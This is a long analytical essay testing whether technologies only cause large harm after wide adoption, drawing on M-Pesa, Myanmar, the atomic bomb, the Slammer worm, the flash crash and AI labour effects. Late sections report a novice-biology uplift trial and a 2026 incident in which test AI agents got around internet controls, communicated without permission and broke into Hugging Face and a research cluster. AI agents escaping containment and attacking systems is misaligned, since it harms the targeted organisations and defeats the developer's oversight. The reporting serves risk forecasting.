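The size of the effect also raises doubts. Each extra agent raised consumption by about 1.2 percent, and the average household had about nine agents nearby. Kaufman (2016), in *Estimating the Value of Mobile Money*, reasons that the first agent probably matters more than the tenth, so M-Pesa as a whole would have raised consumption by roughly 20 percent. He doubts that it made Kenya that much richer.

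Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere, in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?*, object that Suri and Jack ignored business failures, the sales that new traders took from existing ones, and the debts that people ran up through loans on their phones. They cite a government survey in which almost 46 percent of Kenya's small businesses closed within a year of opening. The lost sales are a more serious problem for the estimate than the failures. A woman whose shop had failed by 2014 would have reported lower consumption that year, so the estimate would include her loss. But if a woman near several agents opened a vegetable stall and took half the customers of a man whose stall was farther from any agent, her gain and his loss would both widen the measured gap between households with more agents nearby and those with fewer. The comparison would therefore overstate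 the benefit, although nobody has shown by how much.

For forecasting speed, the date of the effect matters more than the exact number of households. Suri and Jack estimated the effect on poverty only from their 2014 survey, seven years after the launch, so it could have begun considerably earlier. Their estimate also includes the effects of later services that used the same agents, such as M-Shwari, a savings and loan account introduced in 2012.

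### Why M-Pesa spread so fast

M-Pesa launched in 2007 on an existing phone network. Only about 20 percent of Kenyan adults had a mobile phone the year before, but phones were then spreading at their fastest, and M-Pesa worked on the most basic handsets. A new user needed only a Safaricom SIM card and an identity document. Airtime sellers already had shops and customers across the country, and Safaricom recruited many of them as agents.

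Safaricom's size also helped. A payment service is of little use to someone whose relatives aren't on it, and most Kenyans with a phone were Safaricom customers. A smaller operator would have had more trouble attracting users, and therefore agents, who earn commission only when people make transactions.

Regulators placed few restrictions on Safaricom. Kenya had no rules for electronic money, and after less than six months of talks its central bank said it had no objection to the launch. Because M-Pesa accounts paid no interest and offered no loans, Safaricom did not have to follow the rules for banks. Customers could open an M-Pesa account in minutes, while opening a bank account could take weeks. The banks lobbied unsuccessfully for the central bank to restrict M-Pesa or regulate it as a bank.

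Kenyans had poor alternatives to M-Pesa. In 2006 only 18 percent of adults had a formal bank account, and when M-Pesa started the country had about 1,000 cash machines. The average distance to the nearest bank was 9.2 kilometres, according to a 2017 article by the economist Sarah Logan on the news site TechCentral. By 2015 the nearest M-Pesa agent was on average 1.4 kilometres away.

Kenya's success alone does not show which of these conditions mattered most, and mobile money has often done worse in other countries. Suri and Jack note that mobile money reached South Africa and the Philippines before Kenya, yet Logan's article calls M-Pesa Africa's first mobile money platform. This is a small example of how unsuccessful attempts get left out of the histories that forecasters use.

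M-Pesa failed in South Africa. Vodacom, which Vodafone controls, introduced it there in 2010 and closed it in 2016. More than half of South African adults already had bank accounts, and Vodacom had to offer the service in partnership with a bank. Both facts fit the usual explanation for why M-Pesa spread so fast in Kenya. But South Africa is also richer and more urban than Kenya, so the comparison can't show how much either fact mattered.

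According to the Gates Foundation's *The Impact of Mobile Money on Poverty* (2021), half of the households in Niger were willing to pay to send money by phone, but there weren't enough agents to exchange e-float for cash. Demand and a phone network were evidently not sufficient without them.

By the end of 2015, companies were running 271 mobile money services in 93 countries. Customers had registered 411 million accounts but had used only about a third of them in the previous 90 days. In 19 markets, mobile money accounts outnumbered bank accounts. Kenya's adoption of mobile money was close to the fastest on record, so these figures are a better base rate for a new service than Kenya's.

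### How long each stage took

The first table gives the intervals for mobile phones in years, counting from the first handset call in 1973. "Launch" means the first commercial service in each place, and many of the dates are approximate. For the world, the last column uses the effect in Kerala, the earliest of those described above.

| Mobile phones | Invention to launch | Launch to majority use | Launch to measured social effect |
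|---|---|---|---|
| World | 6 | 28 | 18 |
| United States | 10 | 20 | No estimate |
| Kenya | About 20 | About 17 | No estimate |
| Kerala, fishing crews only | 24 | About 1 | A few weeks |
| Niger | 28 | More than 7 | 5 or less |

The one-year figure for Kerala comes from the last region to get phones. Service began there in May 2000, and most crews had a phone by the time the survey ended a year later. Most Keralans did not use phones until years after that.

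The second table dates M-Pesa in two ways. If mobile money counts as a new technology, it was invented in 2003, when Hughes proposed it, and launched in 2007. If it counts as a service on an older technology, the mobile phone, the relevant dates are the first handset call in 1973 and the start of mobile service in Kenya in the early 1990s.

| M-Pesa in Kenya | As a new technology | As a service on mobile phones |
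|---|---|---|
| Invention to launch | 4 years | About 20 years |
| Launch to use by most households | 2 to 3 years | About 16 years |
| Launch to measured effect on coping with setbacks | 3 years or less | About 17 years |
| Launch to measured effect on poverty | 7 years or less | About 21 years |

The choice between the two columns changes the base rate a great deal. Suppose a forecaster uses technologies that spread in Kenya to estimate the time from launch to majority use. If M-Pesa counts as a new technology, the reference class has two cases: the mobile phone, at about 17 years, and M-Pesa, at two or three. The average is about ten years, and a speed limit based on the faster case would be two or three. If M-Pesa is only another use for the phone, the phone is the only case, and the average and the speed limit are both about 17 years.

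The right column depends on the forecast. A forecaster in 1993 asking when mobile phones would change how Kenyans handled money would have needed the longer intervals, because the country still had to build its networks and people still had to buy handsets. By 2007 much of that work was done, so a forecaster asking how soon M-Pesa could make a difference should have expected it to happen within a few years.

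## Harms that grow as more people use a technology

Most Kenyan households were probably already using M-Pesa by the time it had a measurable effect on how they coped with setbacks. The second premise of the speed limit argument is that large harms also come only after a technology is widely used. This premise is most plausible for harms that depend on the number of users, such as debts from mobile loans or jobs lost to software. If it is unreliable even for those harms, forecasters can't use adoption figures to tell when harm will start.

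### Three dates

Testing the premise requires the dates of wide use, harm onset and recognition. Wide use could mean the year when half of a population uses the technology. Harm onset is when the harm first becomes large. Recognition is when a court, regulator or other institution publicly links the harm to the technology.

Suppose a lending app launches in 2010. By 2013 it has left many borrowers with debts they can't repay, by 2015 half of all households use it, and in 2018 a parliamentary inquiry blames it for the debts. The harm took three years and came before wide use, but a historian who relied on the inquiry would conclude that it took eight years and came after. Historical records tend to make harms look slower than they were, because the start of a problem often leaves no documents, while an inquiry does.

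Some simple arithmetic shows how harm onset depends on adoption. If N is the population, A the share of it that uses the technology and h the share of users who suffer serious harm, the number of people harmed is

H = hNA

If the harm counts as large once it affects L people, it becomes large when A reaches L/(hN). In a country of 50 million people, with L at 500,000, an app that ruins 2 percent of its users does large harm once half the population uses it. If the app ruins 10 percent, the harm becomes large at 10 percent adoption, which comes five years earlier on an S-curve that takes ten years to climb from 10 to 90 percent of the population. So even when harm grows in proportion to use, the premise holds only if the harm per user is small enough.

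For mobile loans in Kenya, the apparent delay before harm may depend on which product's launch a forecaster counts from. M-Shwari, the loan service built on M-Pesa, arrived about three years after most households had started using M-Pesa. Any debt trouble among its borrowers therefore came after M-Pesa was in wide use, as the premise predicts. But M-Shwari could lend to people who already had M-Pesa accounts, so a forecaster who counted from M-Shwari's launch might find that the same debts built up within a year or two. Loans can also help a family through a bad month, so a count of unpaid loans would not measure net harm.

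### Phones and Facebook in Myanmar

In 2010 Myanmar's state telephone monopoly was selling SIM cards for more than $1,000, and the country's 51 million people had no more than a million mobile phones, according to Brookings' *Myanmar’s fast-paced mobile phone rollout*. Income per person was barely above $1,000 a year, and only North Korea had fewer phones per head, according to Lee's (2019) history of Myanmar's media. A new, partly civilian government then opened the market. Telenor of Norway and Ooredoo of Qatar had started service by September 2014, and SIM card prices fell to as little as a dollar. Lee puts mobile penetration at more than 50 percent by 2015 and about 90 percent by the end of 2016. Kenya had taken about 17 years to pass 50 percent.

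Many people in Myanmar first used the internet on these phones, and used it mainly for Facebook. In 2016 Facebook and the state operator agreed that using the site would not count against customers' data plans. American Scientist's *Technology has Social Consequences* (2018) reports that Facebook grew from 2 million users in Myanmar in 2014 to 30 million in 2017. But WIRED's *How Facebook’s Rise Fueled Chaos and Confusion in Myanmar* gives Facebook's own estimate of 18 million users, and cites official figures that only about 25 percent of the population, or 13 million people, had internet access.

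These figures can't all be counts of people, since nobody can use Facebook without the internet. According to Brookings, the country had 45 million mobile subscriptions in about 2016, 60 to 80 percent of them on smartphones, and half of the smartphone subscribers used data. That implies 27 to 36 million smartphones and about 14 to 18 million data users, or 26 to 35 percent of the population. The official figure for internet access is just below this range, and Facebook's estimate is at the top of it. The figure of 30 million is closer to the number of smartphones, and it may count accounts rather than people, who can have several each. Official statistics may also have missed people who used Facebook without thinking of it as the internet. In a survey cited by WIRED, 38 percent of respondents got most or all of their news from Facebook, which suggests that the true share of users was nearer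 a third than a quarter.

On 25 August 2017 an armed group from the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Rakhine state in western Myanmar, attacked an army base and up to 30 security posts, killing 12 people. Within hours the army began burning villages and killing and raping their inhabitants. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018) calls an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths conservative. Within a year nearly 725,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh.

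These attacks began three years after the private operators launched and about two years after mobile penetration passed 50 percent. Phones were therefore in wide use before the violence began, as the premise predicts, but the whole sequence took only three years. For Facebook, the order depends on the threshold for wide use. If the threshold is half the population, the violence came before wide use.

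It is much harder to say how far Facebook contributed. In March 2018 Marzuki Darusman, who chaired the UN investigation, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar, according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). The investigators' written report, six months later, was more cautious. It describes Facebook as a useful instrument for people who wanted to spread hatred and criticises the company's response as slow and ineffective, but it leaves open how far posts led to violence and calls for an independent study. The investigators had asked Facebook for data on hate speech in Myanmar, but the company could not provide country-specific data.

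The investigators write far more about the army, which they identify as the main perpetrator. Two light infantry divisions flew into Rakhine in the weeks before the attacks, which suggests that commanders had planned the operation. At the height of the operation, the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, called the Rohingya an "unfinished job" left by earlier governments. He made the remark on Facebook, but governments had been gradually excluding the Rohingya from citizenship since the 1960s, and waves of them had lost their homes in the 1970s and 1990s.

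The 2012 violence in Rakhine also makes it hard to put most of the blame on phones. It killed 192 people by the government's count and displaced more than 140,000, when very few people in the country had a phone. Political parties, monks and officials had spent months preparing for it with publications, speeches, rallies and boycotts of Muslim shops. An army and a nationalist movement that could do this without Facebook could probably have carried out the 2017 attacks without it. Facebook may still have made those attacks larger, or made the Buddhist majority more willing to support them, but nobody has measured either effect.

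Brookings also blames the spread of phones for an earlier wave of attacks on Muslims. In about 2013, reports of a fight between a Muslim shopkeeper and a Buddhist customer spread widely and set off the violence. The private operators had not yet started service, so either the reports travelled mostly by word of mouth or a small number of phones was enough to spread them. If phones did spread the reports, then phones contributed to serious violence before they were widely used.

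Hate speech was appearing in volume on Facebook in Myanmar by 2012 and 2013, and the government at the time raised concerns that people could use the site to incite unrest. WIRED reports that a Human Rights Watch official largely dismissed the danger in 2013, pointing instead to the pamphlets that monks were handing out. UN investigators publicly blamed Facebook about five years later, nearly seven months after the mass expulsions began. A forecaster who dated the harm from the UN's statement would therefore be between seven months and five years late, depending on which violence they counted.

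### Phone coverage and armed conflict

Mobile coverage expanded unevenly in Africa, so researchers can compare places that had it with places that didn't. They can't do this in Myanmar, where phones spread almost everywhere at once. In *Technology and Collective Action*, Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013) divided Africa into 10,674 squares about 55 kilometres across. They recorded which squares had mobile coverage in 2007 and which had at least one deadly incident of organised violence in 2008. About 37 percent of the squares had coverage, and 3.3 percent had at least one such incident.

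Coverage and some kinds of conflict are both more common in cities and near capitals, so Pierskalla and Hollenbach allowed for population, income, terrain, earlier violence and distance from the capital. They estimate that an average square without coverage had about a 1 percent chance of violence in a given year. Coverage raised this by half a percentage point in their simplest models, and by up to three points in models that compared squares within the same country. They found similar effects when they followed the same squares over three years. The evidence was weakest when they allowed for violence in neighbouring squares, since fighting tends to spread. The effect in the simpler models then narrowly missed even a lenient standard of statistical significance, though it held up in the comparisons within countries.

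Pierskalla and Hollenbach's explanation is that rebels have trouble organising. Fighters are tempted to let others take the risks, and scattered groups have to time their attacks together. Phones let commanders check on their men and coordinate them from a distance. Not every fighter needs one, because a group or a village can share a handset. If they are right, this harm depends on a mast and a few phones that rebels can use, and it could begin while most people nearby have no phone.

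*Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (Shapiro and Weidmann, 2015) found the opposite in Iraq. It compared the change in insurgent attacks around each new mobile phone mast with the change elsewhere, using data from 2004 to 2009. Where a mast brought coverage to an area for the first time, violence fell by about 40 percent of its average level. Where a mast only added capacity to an existing network, attacks with homemade bombs did not fall in the same way. This makes it less likely that companies were just building masts in places where violence was already falling.

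In Iraq, mobile phones let residents who disliked the insurgents report them from home, without being seen talking to a soldier. They also let American and Iraqi forces track the insurgents' own phones. The insurgents don't seem to have expected this. They attacked water and electricity networks but spared the phone network, and they threatened companies that were slow to put up masts. In Afghanistan, by contrast, the Taliban ordered operators to switch their masts off at night so that villagers could not call in tips.

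Part of the disagreement between the two studies may come from how people record violence. A killing in a village without phones may never reach a newspaper, so when phone coverage arrives, recorded violence can rise even if actual violence doesn't. Reporters also tend to give the nearest large town as the location, which usually has phone coverage. Shapiro and Weidmann raise both problems with the African study. They doubt the bias explains the whole result, but they think the true effect is probably much smaller than the estimate. Pierskalla and Hollenbach had anticipated some of this bias and counted only incidents with at least one death, which news agencies are less likely to miss. They also found a weaker effect far from capitals, where biased reporting should have produced a stronger one.

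Both results could also be correct. *Coordination and security*, by Shapiro and Siegel, describes two competing effects, since phones help rebels coordinate but also help government supporters. In Iraq, well-equipped forces could act on a tip within hours, while many African governments could not. Bailard (2015) looked for the mechanism by studying ethnic groups instead of squares on a map, and found only mixed support for the two explanations she tested.

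The balance between the two effects might change as phones spread. A few dozen fighters with phones can coordinate an ambush, but a tip line works only if ordinary residents have phones too. Violence might therefore rise early in adoption and fall later, the reverse of what the second premise predicts. This is conjecture, and in Iraq violence fell soon after the masts went up.

### Farming and factories

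Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with the Industrial Revolution. Industry eventually made most people far richer, which is why some people find the comparison reassuring, but the gains came too late for many who lived through the change. Death rates rose in Britain's growing towns in the middle of the nineteenth century, especially among children, as crowding, smoke and dirty water spread disease. In 1854 the physician John Snow traced a cholera outbreak in London to a water pump. London then built a sewer system, and Parliament passed a major Public Health Act in 1875. By a rough count, the bad phase lasted a century.

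The harms from farming may have lasted much longer. Farming fed more people from the same land, but many early farmers seem to have had poorer diets and worse health than earlier foragers. Their larger populations also fought larger wars. On a pessimistic reading, ordinary people did not clearly gain from farming for about ten thousand years.

Both cases fit the second premise if wide use means wide use in the places where the harm occurred. Residents of factory towns were already dying young when much of the world had no factories, so a forecaster who waited for factories to spread worldwide would have dated the harm far too late. The same problem came up with the fishing crews in Kerala.

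Two cases are too few to establish a trend that would predict how long the next bad phase would last. If the bad phase shrank from ten thousand years to one hundred, keeping the same ratio would make the next one last about a year. But the two cases fit a constant decrease of 9,900 years equally well, and that would give the next phase a negative length.

The dates are also very uncertain. If farming's bad phase lasted 3,000 years and industry's lasted 140, applying the same ratio again gives AI a bad phase of about six and a half years. If they lasted 10,000 and 80 years, it gives less than eight months. The result also depends on leaving out technologies such as vaccines, refrigeration and probably electricity, which fairly quickly helped most of the people they reached. With those included, there is no clear trend, because some technologies have a long bad phase and others hardly any.

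A shorter bad phase isn't necessarily milder. An engineered pandemic could kill more people in a year than bad drains would in a century. The speed limit argument is about how soon harm begins, and we can't infer that from how long a bad phase lasts, because a harm that lasts for generations can start in the first few years.

### Young workers and AI

Researchers looking for a large harm from ordinary use of AI have looked hardest at employment. The best-known evidence comes from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, whose monthly records include each worker's job and age. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used these records to compare occupations in which AI can do many of the tasks, such as software development and customer service, with occupations in which it can do few. In data up to September 2025, employment of workers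 aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16 percent in the first group relative to the second, while employment of experienced workers was stable.

The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, with data to the middle of that year, found that the gap had widened to 19 percent. The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* reports the two changes behind this figure. Employment of young workers fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed 40 percent of jobs and grew by 10 percent in the rest. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, which is 19 percent below 1. About half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so the figure does not mean that jobs fell by 19 percent.

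It is also easy to overstate how fast the gap is growing. The Indian Express compares the 19 percent with the 13 percent that the researchers reported a year earlier. But the researchers have since revised their data and methods, and Newsit's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek news report on the revision, puts the gap in July 2025 at 15 percent. On that basis, the gap widened by four percentage points in about a year, not six.

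Brynjolfsson and his colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. InfoCom's *Stanford* (2026), another Greek report, lists their reservations. The gap narrows once they allow for education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Some of the trends began before generative AI was widespread. When they allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring, the size of the gap depends more on the details of the method. That adjustment matters because a company cutting back everywhere will hire fewer young people whether or not it uses AI.

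They also tested other explanations. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, which hurt technology companies in particular. But the gap remained when the researchers excluded those companies, and it kept widening long after rates peaked. Remote work could also explain the gap, because many of the jobs most exposed to AI can be done from home, and employers may be reluctant to hire beginners whom they would have to train over video calls. But the gap remained when the researchers accounted for remote work, too. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the work. One would expect this pattern if AI were responsible, but it is not proof.

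If AI is responsible, the timing seems to count against the second premise. In a survey that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, 46 percent of American adults were using large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) at work by the middle of 2025. The gap for young workers was already about 15 percent, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. So the effect would have appeared before most workers used AI. A defender of the premise could reply that programmers and customer service staff took up AI sooner than most, and that adoption should be measured within those occupations. They could also say the harm is not yet large. The researchers found little or no difference in overall employment between the jobs most and least exposed to AI, and so far nothing close to mass unemployment.

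Researchers, at least, have been unusually quick to recognize harm from AI. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues published their revision within about two months of the end of their data, while Jensen's research on Kerala took ten years to appear. Forecasters who compare AI with older technologies should allow for this difference, because a harm that researchers notice within months will look faster than one they notice after a decade, even if both began equally soon.

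Most of the change has come from employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing large numbers of existing staff. This may explain how an effect could appear so early. A company might need years to reorganise its work around AI, but it can decide in an afternoon not to replace a junior analyst who has left. It might even leave the post empty because its managers expect next year's AI to do the work, so the job would disappear before anyone there had used AI for it.

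## Harms that need only a few users

A drop in hiring across a whole occupation takes small decisions by thousands of employers. Other harms need only one decision or one fault, so the number of people who use a technology is a poor guide to when those harms will come.

When harm grows in proportion to use, each user adds a little to the total. Suppose instead that any user could cause a disaster alone, but very few ever would. Let U be the number of users and p the chance that a given user causes a disaster in a given year. If users act independently, the chance of at least one disaster that year is

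1 − (1 − p)^U

If p is 1 in 10,000, this chance is about 1 percent with a hundred users and 63 percent with ten thousand. Wider use makes a disaster more likely, so the second premise is partly right even here. But a disaster doesn't require any particular level of use, because the first user could cause it. The risk also differs between users, since a government at war is far more likely to use a new weapon than a random customer is to misuse a new app.

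When a disaster is sudden, it is easy to confuse the time from a technology's invention to its first large harm with the time from the start of a harmful event to its full damage. The speed limit argument is about the first interval. A dam can stand for forty years and then flood a valley in an hour. People planning an evacuation need to know how fast the valley would flood, but that speed can't be used to predict how long the dam will stand.

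### The atomic bomb

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium atoms could split, a process called fission. American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and on Nagasaki three days later. Estimates of how many people the bombs had killed by the end of that year range from about 110,000 to 210,000.

In 1945 only one government had the bomb, and no household or business yet used fission for anything. The first nuclear power station to supply a public grid opened in 1954, so the destruction of two cities came nine years before ordinary adoption began. The later history doesn't fit the premise either, because the number of countries with nuclear weapons has grown from one to nine and none has used one in war since 1945.

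A harm that needs few users can still take a great deal of work. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion to build the atomic bomb. It depended on heavy industry and large supplies of electricity, which the United States already had. Germany started a nuclear programme in April 1939 but never built a bomb. The time from discovery to use was so short partly because one rich country at war decided to pay for the work. Another country, or the United States in peacetime, might have taken much longer.

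The damage was lasting. Radiation sickness went on killing people for months, and survivors had higher rates of cancer for decades.

### The Slammer worm

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone having to open a file. The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. Within ten minutes it had infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable computers, according to Moore, Paxson and colleagues in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003). They counted 74,856 infected internet addresses in the first half hour and think the true number was higher.

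*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), an earlier report by the same researchers, puts the doubling time at 8.5 seconds. Code Red, a worm that infected more than 359,000 computers in July 2001, took 37 minutes to double, about 260 times as long.

Computer worms that spread to random targets follow the same logistic curve that economists use for the adoption of hybrid corn. Slammer's infections initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, which gives a growth rate k of about 0.082 per second. At that rate, going from 10 to 90 percent of vulnerable machines would take 4.39/0.082, or about 54 seconds. Slammer followed this curve at first but slowed after about three minutes because its own traffic was clogging the networks.

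The worm could spread only because a great many people had already connected their computers to the internet, and tens of thousands of those computers were running a particular Microsoft database program. Infecting them took only one worm and perhaps one author. Moore and colleagues calculate that a worm this fast could infect a population of only 20,000 machines in under an hour, so the targets need not be very common. The author didn't have to be especially careful, either. The worm's code for choosing new targets contained two mistakes, which stopped many copies from ever reaching parts of the internet.

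Slammer did its damage by flooding networks. It carried no instructions to steal or destroy anything. The flooding led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures, and the worm disabled the data terminals of the emergency call service in Bellevue, a city near Seattle. Most of this was temporary. Moore and colleagues think a worm that had a malicious payload, or that exploited a more widespread weakness, would probably have been far worse.

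System administrators reacted quickly by ordinary standards, and many sites were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour. But the worm had infected almost every vulnerable machine within minutes. Microsoft had released a fix for the weakness months earlier, but many administrators had not installed it.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, when investors were nervous, an American mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company's program sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. According to the official timeline quoted in *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the program started at 2:32 p.m. and sold about 35,000 contracts in the next 13 minutes, as prices fell rapidly and buyers disappeared.

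The fall spread from futures to shares. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60 percent away from what they had been moments before, according to the official report by the US stock and futures regulators, the SEC and CFTC. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. At 2:45 p.m. an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 p.m. most were close to where they had started. The main indices ended the day about 3 percent down.

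This can happen without anyone behaving unusually. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest automated traders kept to their usual pattern as prices fell. These traders buy and soon resell, so they hold little at any one time. Together with slower traders who did the same job, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, while the fund was trying to sell 75,000. Economists still disagree about how much that sale contributed to the crash, and prosecutors later charged a trader in London with contributing to it by placing fake orders.

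The harm required automated trading to be widespread among professional firms in closely linked markets, but not among the public. Many of the extreme trades came from ordinary investors' orders, including standing instructions to sell a share if its price dropped. An investor could therefore lose money because of automated trading without ever using it.

Most of the damage was undone. The exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, but many others at badly depressed prices stood, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash* claims that the crash did lasting harm to investors' confidence. Any such harm is hard to separate from the effect of the financial crisis, which had wiped out far more of their savings less than two years earlier.

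The table gives both intervals for all three cases. As with adoption lags, the first interval depends heavily on the starting date.

| Event | Counting from | Time until the event | Start of event to full damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombings | Discovery of fission, December 1938 | 6 years 8 months | Seconds for the blast, months for radiation sickness |
| Atomic bombings | First test of a bomb, July 1945 | 3 weeks | The same |
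| Slammer | Start of the internet, 1983 | 20 years | About 10 minutes |
| Slammer | Discovery of the weakness, July 2002 | 6 months | The same |
| Flash crash | Launch of the E-mini, 1997 | 13 years | Under half an hour |

The Slammer worm spread across the internet in ten minutes, and critics of the speed limit argument sometimes cite events this fast. Because Slammer came two decades into the history of the internet, it is not evidence that AI will do large harm soon after its introduction. It does show that a society relying on people to notice a problem and respond may act too late to prevent the damage. The atomic bomb is the only clear case of a technology doing large and lasting harm before wide use. One case is enough to refute a premise about every technology, but not to estimate how often the premise fails.

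### Novices in a biology laboratory

Several of the AI harms that people worry about most would need few users. Someone might use a language model to help make a biological weapon or attack a computer network, or an AI system might do damage its developer never intended. For biological weapons, the obvious question is how much a model helps someone who lacks the skills.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public experiment on this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without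 the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet alone.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The volunteers with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. The closest to significance was for growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without.

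Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that AI makes success less likely. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish.

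The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn most novices into capable virologists, but much weaker evidence that the models made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but the tasks proved far harder. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

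The study also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make the volunteers' success rates too high as a guide. Other features would make them too low. The volunteers had four hours of training in using the models, 40 percent of those with access never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to look at, and the models are now more than a year old. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

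The average novice is a poor guide to the risk of a harm that one person could cause. Five volunteers finished the core tasks without AI, and an attacker might well resemble them more than the other 71. If a hundred people a year tried to build such a weapon, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, making each of them 1.4 times as likely to succeed would raise the yearly risk from about 1 percent to about 1.4 percent. The risk would rise further if AI also persuaded more people to try, but a trial that pays its volunteers to attend can't measure that.

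### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using weaker safeguards than it applies to its public products. The tests used many agents, which are copies of a model that each work through a long task without supervision. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model most responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release, so it had no public users.

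METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, examined the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Around 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which started on 11 July and began to wind down the next day.

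Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models had caused it. OpenAI discovered this on 20 July, although in late May one of its teams had seen agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. As with Slammer, there was time to prevent the damage, but most of it happened before the response.

That damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to a small set of internal datasets and several credentials used by its services, but no sign of tampering with its public models. In updates to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used accounts on four other services. Agents later gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, but the company says customer data was not affected. OpenAI locked away the prototype and delayed some of its training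 runs.

These accounts have limits. OpenAI was investigating itself, and it could remove confidential details from METR's report, although METR says the report lost nothing important to its conclusions. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, so the counts are approximate.

One company started all 700 agents during one set of tests, so they don't count as 700 users. The Manhattan Project had to recruit, house and pay its workers, whereas a company with enough computing power can run thousands of copies of a model. An AI harm could therefore require a great deal of labour but very few people. For now, few organisations have the computers to run the most capable models on this scale, which limits the number of places where such an incident could start.

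### What remains of the second premise

The second premise is still reasonable for harms that build up person by person, such as debts from mobile loans or the loss of jobs. It fails for nuclear weapons, and an engineered disease or an attack on computer networks does not require most people to be using AI first. Some harms may be a mixture, like the violence in Myanmar, which needed an army and perhaps also a large audience on Facebook.

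Large harm probably does require something to be widespread already, even if it isn't the new technology itself. Slammer needed connected computers, and the bomb needed heavy industry. But this gives the speed limit argument little support, because much of what an AI system would need to do harm, including the internet and the services that run on it, is already in place. How long people take to start using chatbots therefore has little bearing on when AI could cause large harm. The delay depends on what is still missing, which may be practical skill and materials for a biological weapon, and may be very little for a cyberattack.

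The Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI calls a "warning shot", shows that AI agents can break into a real company's systems without anyone telling them to. It would also be a mistake to infer that a catastrophe is close, because breaking into one company, which noticed and recovered, is far from disabling a country's hospitals or power supply. Small incidents can make large ones less likely, because people fix the weaknesses they reveal. A month after the flash crash, American regulators approved automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares, and OpenAI has tightened its controls since July. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe from incidents of this size, a forecaster would need to know how many of them usually come before one. Nobody has that figure for AI yet, and some large harms, such as the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, have come without a smaller one first.

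## Which past cases are comparable to AI

The atomic bomb destroyed two cities less than seven years after the discovery of fission, while mobile phones took 28 years from their first commercial service to reach about half the world. A forecaster who compares AI with the bomb will expect large harm much sooner than one who compares it with the phone. The third premise of the speed limit argument is that AI belongs in the same reference class as past technologies. Those technologies differ so much that the premise is hard to judge until someone specifies which features matter.

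### Five questions

If the aim is to forecast how soon AI could do harm, the features that matter are the ones that affect timing. The cases described so far suggest five questions:

1. Does the technology run on infrastructure that is already in place?
2. Can individuals adopt it, or do organisations have to change first?
3. Does its harm need wide use?
4. Does it act without a user directing each step?
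5. Can it speed up its own development?

Technologies spread faster when they can use existing infrastructure, as M-Pesa did, and individuals tend to adopt them faster than organisations do. A harm that requires only a few users can occur before the technology is widely used. A technology that acts without direction can do far more than its users have time to supervise. If a technology speeds up its own development, a dangerous version could follow a harmless one sooner than past progress would suggest.

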